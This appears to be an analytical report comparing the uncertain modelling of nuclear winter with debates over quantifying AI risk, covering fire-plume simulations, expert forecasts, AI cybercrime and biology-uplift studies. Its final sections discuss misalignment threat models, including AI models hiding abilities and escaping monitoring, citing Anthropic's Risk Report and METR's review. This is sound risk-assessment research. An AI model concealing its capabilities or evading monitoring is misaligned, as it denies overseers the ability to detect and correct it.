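In the tropics, the stratosphere begins at about 15 kilometres. A plume starting at a height of 1 kilometre must be about 56 °C warmer than its surroundings to reach it. In the Berkeley simulations, large city fires produced plumes at most about 25 to 35 °C warmer, enough to rise 6 to 9 kilometres, and mixing with cooler air would reduce that rise.

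The Berkeley team then simulated the Los Alamos fire. In dry air, the smoke collected at about 5 kilometres. At 70 percent relative humidity, it rose to 12 kilometres, where the stratosphere began in the Los Alamos set-up. Wagman and colleagues had found a similar effect: smoke collected at about 15 kilometres in moist air and 8 kilometres in dry air.

This is a strong reason to doubt the height that Reisner and colleagues calculated. It doesn't prove that Mills's figure is right, because moisture also produces rain. The Berkeley simulations did not let rain wash out soot, and the 20 percent loss in the regional war studies is still an assumption. Over India and Pakistan, the stratosphere begins higher, at 16 to 19 kilometres, so smoke at 12 kilometres would have to rise several more kilometres to escape rain. Moisture also did not keep the smoke aloft in Livermore's low-fuel case. The Berkeley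 fire had about as much fuel as that case but burned most of it within about an hour, and a slower fire would give off less heat at any moment.

The two sides also disagree about how long a fire keeps sending smoke upwards. Reisner and colleagues simulated 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. Reisner's team replied that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early, before the fire uses up the thin material that burns fastest. That may be true of a suburb, but it is harder to accept for a city like Hamburg, where thick timbers made up much more of the fuel.

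### What recent wildfires show

The Kuwait oil fires had cast doubt on self-lofting, in which sunlight warms smoke and makes it rise, but forest fires have since provided much better evidence for it. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent a few tenths of a million tonnes of smoke about 12 kilometres high. Only a few percent of the smoke was soot, but according to Coupe and colleagues, the sun warmed the smoky air by about 7 °C and lifted it above 20 kilometres within a few weeks. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 also rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months.

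The Canadian wildfire smoke probably rose higher than the Kuwaiti smoke because it started higher. Thunderclouds created by the Canadian fires carried the smoke up, and it began its own climb near the top of the troposphere. Much of the Kuwaiti smoke started far lower. Wildfires therefore support the part of the theory about smoke already at 12 kilometres. They can't show whether a burning city would lift smoke that high, since a city holds different fuel and would ignite almost all at once after a nuclear explosion.

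The Canadian and Australian fires each put between about 6,000 and 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the regional war in the models puts in at least 250 times as much. Smoke from northern forest fires has also tended to stay north of 30 degrees north, and no observation has tested the models' prediction that soot from a war would spread over both hemispheres.

Past city fires haven't settled the matter. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for signs of cooling after American bombers burned 69 Japanese cities in 1945. They could not formally detect any because the sunlight and temperature records and the amount of smoke that reached the stratosphere were too uncertain, so their result is compatible with either side's view.

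### Two official reviews

The committee behind the National Academies' 2025 report traced a chain of cause and effect from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to society, and proposed four wars for future modelling:

- 2,000 warheads, a large war between major nuclear powers
- 400 warheads, a moderate one
- 150 warheads, a war between regional powers
- a single warhead

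The committee's largest scenario has fewer than half as many weapons as the war in Coupe and colleagues' study. Congress had not included fallout in the committee's task, so even a complete answer would have omitted one of the main causes of death in older estimates.

The National Academies committee judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but fires, war plans, ecosystems and societies much less. It also found that uncertainty builds up at every step. For that reason, it did no modelling of its own, did not predict an outcome for any of its four war scenarios, and gave no overall figure for deaths or cooling. Ross notes that it also mostly avoided saying which of the conflicting studies deserved more trust.

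The committee was understandably cautious, but it gave policymakers less than its predecessor had. In 1985 the National Research Council also faced enormous uncertainty, but it still published a range for the amount of smoke, so readers could see how bad the problem might be. Uncertainty grows along the chain, which is a good reason to distrust a precise death toll. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would be catastrophic, because that claim doesn't depend on the earlier steps. Some uncertainties also matter less than they appear to. The committee itself noted that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little extra sunlight.

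The model comparisons that the committee recommended would help more than the exchange between Robock and Reisner did, because they could show whether two fire models disagree when both start with the same fuel and weather.

The United Nations panel due to report in 2027 has the broader task of assessing physical and social effects from the local to the planetary scale. When the General Assembly voted for the study in 2024, China was the only nuclear-armed country in favour, and the United States abstained. Outside researchers were contributing evidence by February 2026.

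### Do institutional interests explain the split?

Ross argues that institutional interests largely explain the disagreement. If the smoke from an enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's harvests too, even a successful first strike would be a disaster for the country that launched it. Robock and Toon call this "self-assured destruction". Ross thinks Los Alamos and Livermore have a reason to doubt this idea, because they design nuclear weapons and benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees both laboratories, helped to pay for the 2018 study. Ross also complains that laboratory scientists don't work with their civilian colleagues, who learn about the laboratories' research from conferences and journals.

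Some of Ross's evidence is weak. He gives a lot of weight to a remark by Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, who told the National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject affected national security and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for milder estimates, but it could just as well be ordinary advice to be careful.

The civilian scientists have commitments too. Robock (2021) presented the famine research in slides that a campaign against nuclear war put on its website. That is reasonable if he believes the results, but it gives him a stake in them. Governments and activists also interpret the same findings to support their own positions. Ossoff (2016) describes how supporters of disarmament cited the newer studies as proof that nuclear weapons are unacceptable, while others thought the studies strengthened the case for deterrence.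 The French and Russian governments were among those who considered them unhelpful or inconclusive.

Each side's interests may help explain its choices. Assuming a suburban target, dry air and a short fire leads to less soot in the stratosphere, while assuming heavy fuel loads and little rain leads to more. But who funded a simulation is not evidence of how much fuel there is in Karachi. The assumption of dry air would be just as questionable if a disarmament group had made it, and the point about concrete buildings deserves an answer even though a weapons laboratory raised it. Ross accepts that criticism of the civilian studies is often legitimate.

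His theory also does not easily explain Livermore's 2020 study, in which scientists at a weapons laboratory found that a regional war could cool the planet if the cities held enough fuel. Reisner and colleagues likewise reported that their climate model's results agreed with those of the civilian models when they gave it the same soot.

Ross is more convincing when he asks for more cooperation, because outsiders can only check a simulation if they can repeat it. When the Berkeley researchers tried to recreate the Los Alamos fire, nobody had published or archived its exact heat output, so they had to estimate it from a figure in the paper and the fuel load that Robock's group had calculated.

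## Did being calculable set nuclear risk apart from speculative risks?

After four decades of research, scientists still disagree about whether a regional nuclear war would cool the planet. This disagreement counts against the view that analysts could work out the danger of nuclear war from physics, whereas warnings about advanced AI are only speculation.

### The argument and who makes it

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

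1. Analysts knew how nuclear weapons kill people, because they had seen it in Japan and measured it in tests.
2. They could calculate the harm from a given attack, one step at a time.
3. The results were accurate enough to act on.
4. Speculative risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI, have no observed mechanism and no such calculation, so they give governments no result to act on.

On this view, governments were right to act on estimates of nuclear death tolls and should ask for comparable estimates before they restrict AI. The death tolls didn't have to be exact, as long as someone could check and correct each step.

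"Mechanistic computability" is a label for the property that supposedly sets nuclear risk apart from speculative risks. Nobody seems to defend the argument under that name, but some people come close. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes him, the economist Tyler Cowen asked well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and pointed out that such models exist for COVID and climate change. He didn't insist that people like the models, so he was asking for a model to examine, not one already proven accurate. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives similarly objected that AI pessimists lack the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports arguments about climate change.

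Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make the most careful version of this argument in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that in most established fields, analysts know roughly what can go wrong and have statistical models of how often it does. If a new drug might damage the liver, for example, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how common it will be. With the most advanced AI, many possible harms "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined", so analysts can't assign probabilities to them. The paper concludes that analysts should imagine possible disasters more systematically, not that we should ignore the risk.

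These writers compare AI with climate change, disease, medicine and finance, not with nuclear war. But nuclear war looks like an even better example for their purpose, because so much of the calculation is physics.

The argument depends on four things that are easy to confuse:

- a demonstrated mechanism, meaning that we know at least one way the harm happens
- a bounded harm, meaning that we know roughly how bad it could get
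- a complete list of mechanisms, meaning that nothing important is missing
- a probability that the event will happen at all

A simple formula shows why they differ:

expected deaths = Σ *P*(*s*) × *D*(*s*)

One way to measure the risk from a possible war is to multiply the chance that it happens by the number of people it would kill. Cold War analysts estimated the deaths for a few wars. They needed a demonstrated mechanism to do this, and their estimate could be much too low if their list of mechanisms was incomplete. They didn't estimate the chance of war, because their models began with the war already under way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar product for AI, defining risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. In those terms, the nuclear models mostly calculated the consequence and assumed the threat.

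### How large were the errors?

Some parts of the calculation proved much more reliable than others:

| Part of the calculation | How analysts checked it | Size of the error or spread | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast distances | Weapons tests | Small over flat ground, uncertain in cities | No large error found |
| Yield of Castle Bravo | The test itself | 15 Mt instead of 5 or 8 Mt | The explosion |
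| Area of local fallout | Fallout maps from four tests | Best model within a factor of two for 11 of 14 contours | Comparison with the maps |
| Time debris stays in the stratosphere | Samples of air and rain | Forecast of 5–10 years, but often 2 or less | Fallout came down early |
| Radiation dose that kills half | New analysis of Hiroshima deaths | 220–450 rads | Physicists recalculated the doses |
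| Deaths from 1 Mt airbursts | A second casualty model | 1.5–4.1 times as many with mass fires | Outside researchers redid the sums |
| Soviet missiles in 1961 | Later intelligence | 234 warheads assumed to explode, but only 4–10 missiles existed | Intelligence improved |
| Deaths from an attack on US silos | Recalculation with other assumptions | 0.8–18.3 million | Senators asked for a review |
| Economic damage from an electromagnetic pulse | Two models with the same inputs | Tenfold | A commission ran both models |
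| Smoke from a large war | Other estimates | 20–650 million tonnes | A committee published its range |
| Average cooling over land | Better climate models | About 30 °C at first, later 10–20 °C | Modellers added oceans and winds |

(Accounts differ on what Bravo's designers expected. The figure of 8 Mt comes from the government booklet that Atomic Archive reproduces.)

The second premise holds up well for the physics. When analysts could measure what they had calculated, they usually found their mistakes within a few years. The estimates that differed by a factor of twenty or more concerned things no weapons test could have settled: Soviet missiles, the attack and shelter assumptions for the silos, and the smoke from burning cities.

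An effect can also be calculable without anyone calculating it. RAND analysts were already predicting firestorms in 1952, but outsiders didn't publish a casualty model for them until 1986. Because planners left fire out, their estimates omitted the deaths it would cause, and more accurate blast measurements couldn't correct that.

The reliable parts also cost a great deal. Frankel and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $8 trillion, in 2012 dollars, for the American nuclear arsenal up to 1996, and put research on weapons effects at less than 0.5 percent of the total, which could still be tens of billions of dollars. So nuclear harm was calculable partly because the government paid for decades of tests and research, mostly on the effects that military planners cared about. It spent very little on studying how a damaged society would feed itself or restore its electricity.

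### Were all the mechanisms known?

Before 1945, nuclear weapons were themselves a speculative risk. In 1942, three years before the first test, physicists at a Berkeley seminar led by Robert Oppenheimer considered whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the atmosphere and kill everything that breathes. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019), calculations showed that this was virtually impossible, and the Manhattan Project used them to justify going ahead with the test.

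The danger was speculative because nobody had ever observed such a reaction, yet the physicists could still calculate it, so it is hard to treat "calculable" and "speculative" as opposites. The same scientists knew much less about the bomb itself. Their predictions for the first test ranged from no nuclear explosion to 45 kt, and the result was about 21 kt.

Once testing began, officials kept finding effects they hadn't expected. In July 1946 the Navy exploded a bomb 90 feet underwater at Bikini. The column of water it threw up collapsed into a radioactive mist that coated almost every ship in the test. Nobody had planned for decontamination. In 1962 the Starfish Prime test filled the radiation belts around the Earth with electrons, which ruined the communications satellite Telstar 1 within months and damaged others. High-altitude tests over the Pacific also cut off long-distance radio for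 hours, up to 600 miles away.

In the mid-1970s booklet from Atomic Archive, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency admitted that many of the important discoveries had come "by accident". It also warned that scientists could assess heavy fallout and extra ultraviolet light separately, but didn't know whether the two together would make people, animals and plants much more vulnerable to disease. Listing more individual effects wouldn't answer that question. At the time, nobody had yet calculated how smoke would affect the climate, which may be the deadliest effect of all.

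Frankel and colleagues doubt that a future surprise would lower estimates of the harm, because each past surprise revealed a new kind of damage. They are probably right about new discoveries, but later research can show that a newly discovered effect is smaller than people feared, as happened with ozone.

The first premise is therefore true only in a limited sense. Analysts knew several ways nuclear weapons kill, but before 1982 they never had a complete list, and they couldn't have known how incomplete it was. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with established fields, and that contrast works better for liver damage than for nuclear war.

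*Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay by Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on this history to respond to a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They think the comparison relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger, in which the harm is sudden, extreme and direct. They prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples of such damage from AI include disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, which they say are already disrupting society. They also worry that the older picture encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

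The essay helps counter the calculability argument by showing that nuclear war also had indirect and disputed effects. But its analogy with AI is loose. Scientists broadly agree on what a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would do, and they can measure smoke from wildfires, but there is no similar agreement on how much disinformation it takes to break a democracy. Nuclear winter also wouldn't be slow, since most models show severe cooling within weeks. And even if the essay's examples are more urgent, that is little evidence about whether AI could also cause a sudden catastrophe.

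### How far was the harm bounded?

Cold War models were better at estimating the minimum harm from a nuclear war than the maximum. Frankel and colleagues conclude that existing knowledge can provide a useful lower bound for the physical effects of a very large war. Analysts could add up the deaths from blast and fallout and be fairly sure that hunger, disease and fire would add more. But this minimum applies only to the attack they assumed, and the 1958 study assumed far more Soviet missiles than existed.

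Research also made some of the worst possibilities seem less likely. Scouras lists successive proposed routes to human extinction: burning the atmosphere, then worldwide fallout, then, in the 1970s, loss of the ozone layer, and then nuclear winter. Scientists learned that fallout was limited in area, duration and strength, which ruled out the scenario of Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, in which worldwide fallout kills the last survivors.

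Scouras goes further and thinks humans would survive to repopulate the Earth in every credible scenario. He may well be right, but for nuclear winter he relies mainly on the observation that few scientists consider it an extinction threat. Expert agreement is evidence, but the argument needs a calculated limit.

The gap between the minimum death toll and extinction is also very large. The famine estimates alone range from 255 million to 5.3 billion people without food. Analysts could therefore put rough limits on deaths in the first weeks of a specified attack, but not on total deaths.

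### How likely is a nuclear war?

Researchers study the chance of nuclear war with formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys, according to a 2025 Harvard Kennedy School seminar announcement, and every method has limitations. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) explains that politics and human decisions are harder to model on a computer than climate or epidemics. Most estimates are therefore expert judgements.

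Even the people who managed the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 disagreed about how dangerous it had been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Historians now know that a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo, but Scouras thinks one could still argue for either figure.

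The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947, is little help in measuring nuclear risk. Its editors have never defined the scale, so nobody can say whether five minutes to midnight means twice the risk of ten. They also change it too rarely to reflect a two-week crisis.

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 20 percent. Only 18 gave answers in the most common range, 1 to 9 percent. No attack happened, but this shows only that those who answered 100 percent were wrong. If the true chance had been 20 percent, there would still have been no attack four times out of five.

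More extreme forecasts are easier to test. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised OTA on its nuclear war study, put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 percent a year. The chance of getting through *n* years without an attack is then:

chance of no attack = (1 − 0.2)^*n*

This gives 11 percent for ten years and about 1.4 percent for the 19 years to 2026. Garwin's figure was almost certainly too high, at least as an average for the whole period. David Albright, a nuclear weapons analyst, had estimated less than 1 percent over ten years.

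Estimates still differed widely when analysts used more formal methods. Matthew Bunn calculated a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, while John Mueller put the chance of success at less than one in a million per attempt. The figures aren't directly comparable, but at Mueller's odds terrorists would have to make more than 340,000 attempts in ten years to reach Bunn's figure.

In the largest survey of experts, Williams and colleagues asked in 2024 for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts, 1 percent among 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 10 percent among 401 members of the public. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24, 0.05 and 0.5 percent a year.

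Individual answers varied widely around the medians, with the middle half of the experts ranging from 1 to 18.5 percent. For a war that would kill 100 million people, that range puts the expected deaths anywhere from 1 million to 18.5 million, while doubling the death toll would only double them. The superforecasters' answers are not clearly more reliable, because most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. Nobody knows how well they predict rare disasters over two decades.

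Asking about one crisis at a time doesn't remove the disagreement either. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029 involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of each further step, from 100 more deaths to a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use and finally an attack on a US state. If a crisis passes through every step in order, the chance of reaching the last one is:

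*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If one expert gives each of five escalation steps a 30 percent chance and another gives each 60 percent, their final estimates are 0.24 and 7.8 percent, so a twofold difference at each step becomes a 32-fold difference overall. The Carnegie Endowment study, which also let participants allow for a crisis that skipped steps, found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty" and attributed most of it to real disagreement about how wars escalate, not to the forecasting method.

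It also cites a more extreme case from March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02 percent, four million times the lowest. All the errors in the table are far smaller than that.

### Where the contrast holds

Nuclear analysts did have evidence that people who worry about losing control of AI lack. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and engineers could check their blast and fallout calculations against measurements from hundreds of tests. Nobody has observed an AI system taking lasting control away from people. Someone who doubts that it could happen has to judge a longer chain of steps than someone who doubts the blast calculations, and several of those steps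 have never been observed.

The defence that large errors need not matter is also partly right. As Frankel and colleagues argued, doubling a toll of 100 million would probably not change a president's decision. The third premise is therefore strongest for an all-out war and weakest for limited attacks, where officials needed better numbers.

But if errors of that size don't matter, the case for taking nuclear war seriously can't have depended on detailed calculation. The photographs from Hiroshima and a rough count of warheads would have been enough to show that an all-out war would be a catastrophe.

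Governments also act on nuclear risks that nobody has calculated. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 percent chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment reports that this fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said even a rise from 5 to 15 percent would have been serious. These numbers were judgements about one leader's intentions, and no weapons test could have checked them.

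The fourth premise is too broad because it treats all AI risks alike. A dangerous virus developed with AI would kill people through infectious disease, which is a well-understood mechanism. Epidemiologists could estimate the deaths for an assumed virus, much as nuclear analysts did for an assumed attack. Carpenter and colleagues would object that nobody knows what such a weapon would look like or how someone would use it. That is a real difficulty, but the analysts of 1958 also had to invent the attack whose deaths they calculated. The premise is more convincing for loss of control, because the mechanism itself is disputed.

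## What standard of modelling is it fair to ask of AI threat models?

Many critics ask people who believe in a disputed mechanism for a better threat model, meaning an explicit account of who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and with what result. The 1958 war game was a threat model in this sense, with assumed targets, a count of weapons and a death toll. Researchers disagree about what an AI threat model should contain, and some ask for things that no model of nuclear war had.

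### Steps, numbers or scenarios?

The most modest standard for an AI threat model is that it include explicit causal steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in vague terms, without showing how today's systems could become a threat to humanity. Chin divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the path between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin does this for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, but does not try to quantify the paths.

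It is hard to object to asking for a step-by-step path, because without one nobody can say which step they doubt. But a path shows only that a disaster is conceivable, and adding detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. Some disasters also don't follow a single path. Chin notes that small failures in a complex system can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. A path can also be correct but incomplete. For example, a planner in 1960 could have traced every step from an explosion to a collapsed house without considering the smoke.

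Other researchers want numerical estimates of risk and a limit to compare them with. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI systems in military and other safety-critical uses should meet risk thresholds like those for nuclear power. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower.

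Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both, and that they use an arms race with China and speculative "existential" risks to excuse weaker standards.

The objection to developers setting their own limits is persuasive. A numerical limit makes sense for a system with a defined job, such as software that helps officers choose targets, because testers can count its mistakes. It is much harder to apply to loss of control, which nobody has observed. The precedent for such limits comes from nuclear reactors, and Cold War models of casualties in a nuclear war never had to meet one.

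Starr's limit would also be a poor guide to the largest disasters if we applied it only to individuals. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would just meet the limit, because each person's yearly chance of dying from it would be 1 in 10,000. Over a century, the chance of extinction would be about 1 percent. Risk analysts therefore also consider societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people. But to set a limit on it, they need some estimate of how likely such an event is.

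Carpenter and colleagues doubt that such estimates mean much for the most advanced AI. An analyst has to list separate outcomes and give them probabilities that add up to 1. If the list leaves out something important, the other figures are unreliable. The analyst could add "anything else" to the list, but would then have to guess how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly become far more powerful.

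This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI. The Federation of American Scientists replies that policymakers can't avoid making assumptions about AI's future, so they should make them explicit, and that waiting for definitive evidence may be risky. Even a government that rejects every estimate assumes something about the danger, whichever choice it makes. In 2022, American officials acted on an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, though such estimates were no more reliable.

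Carpenter and colleagues would start from imagined disasters, an idea they borrow from an American terrorism insurance programme. In that programme, insurers estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios. Underwriters, who judge risks for insurers, would then independently estimate how likely each scenario was and how much damage it would do, so the people who wrote a frightening scenario would not also decide how probable it was. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a detailed but implausible scenario would receive little weight.

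Nuclear history supports combining the two kinds of work. Researchers suggested that smoke might affect the climate long before anyone calculated how much, and the 1958 scenario was detailed but assumed far too many Soviet missiles. With AI, underwriters would have less to work with than usual, because they normally rely on past claims and there are none for loss of control.

### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

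Cybercrime is a better subject for numbers, because it happens every day. A simple model multiplies four terms:

yearly damage = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

*N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from each success. Analysts calculate the total damage with and without AI, and attribute the difference to AI.

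The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get through several stages, such as breaking in, running harmful code and moving through the victim's network:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the chance of completing a stage after completing the one before. With six stages and a 70 percent chance at each, about 12 percent of attempts succeed. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 80 percent, 26 percent succeed. Here is the whole calculation with invented figures:

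| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 12% | 26% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Yearly damage | $120 million | $412 million |

The total more than triples, although three of the four terms rise by only 10 or 20 percent.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of this kind, ranging from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to espionage by governments. They describe the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). For the case without AI, they used records of past attacks, mostly from before criminals widely adopted AI. They then asked estimators how each term would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular hacking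 problems.

Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Each expert had to make 50 separate estimates, so for the other eight models Murray and colleagues prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025, and rose most for phishing. It fell for government espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall was partly due to the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

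For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each stage never differed by more than 15 percent. For amounts, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 percent lower. Three of the four terms in the formula are amounts. If all three were 70 percent lower, the total would be 2.7 percent as large (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), a 37-fold difference. In practice, the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the damage differed by at most a little more than tenfold.

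The human experts were also an imperfect benchmark. One gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

Some of the terms are easier to measure than others:

- **Damage per success** is probably the easiest, because police, government agencies and security companies publish figures. But victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and ransom payments vary wildly from year to year.
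- **Chance of success** is harder, because attackers rarely reveal their failures. Researchers could test some stages by comparing people with and without AI, though not for government spies.
- **Attackers and attempts** are the hardest to count, since criminals don't publish their staff numbers and nobody can count attacks that go undetected.

Researchers can also measure an AI's hacking skill. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. But there are no data on how much a higher score changes any term in the formula, so the estimators had to guess. Neither benchmark tests an AI's ability to trick people, which is the main skill in phishing, so the phishing scenario, which had the largest rise, rested on some of the weakest evidence.

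Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, especially since they left out improvements in defence and assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard. The models are still useful because they show where experts disagree, and a critic who thinks the total is too high can say which term is wrong. Cybercrime happens all the time, so researchers could eventually compare the predicted totals with real losses, which nobody has been able to do for nuclear war. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes as criminals and defenders adapt to each other.

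### Testing one step in the laboratory

Researchers have directly tested one step in the threat model for biological weapons. Many people worry that AI could help untrained people do laboratory work that used to require an expert. Carpenter and colleagues describe an earlier RAND exercise in which teams playing hostile groups planned a biological attack. Access to AI made little difference to their plans, but planning an experiment is much easier than carrying one out.

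Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results didn't know which group each person was in.

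Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than a planned one.

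The trial also tested forecasters. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of people without AI and 27 percent of people with it would finish the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, which showed that the work was harder than the forecasters thought. But their figures also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio is within the trial's range of uncertainty, so they may have been right about how much AI helps.

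Like a weapons test, the trial measured one step under particular conditions. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attempt would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the AI to examine, so a more skilled user might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, which matters more now because the models they tested are more than a year old and current ones are much stronger.

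### Checking a company's own estimate

AI companies estimate the danger of their own products, much as the Pentagon estimated the deaths from attacks that Schlesinger wanted to be able to threaten. In both cases, the estimator has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several threat models, including one for misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims that its developers didn't intend.

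Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Others concern whether monitoring and security would prevent a catastrophe if a model was misaligned, and the seventh is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Setting out the claims separately is a strength, because a critic can accept some and reject others.

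METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models and investigates their risks, reviewed the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well.

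The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low without accepting much of its argument. Working safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but if it is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each new model weakens the case.

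METR has been similarly critical of Anthropic's estimates of a different risk, that AI could automate research and speed it up dangerously. Anthropic called this risk very low in February 2026, but in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. In its review of the August estimate, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

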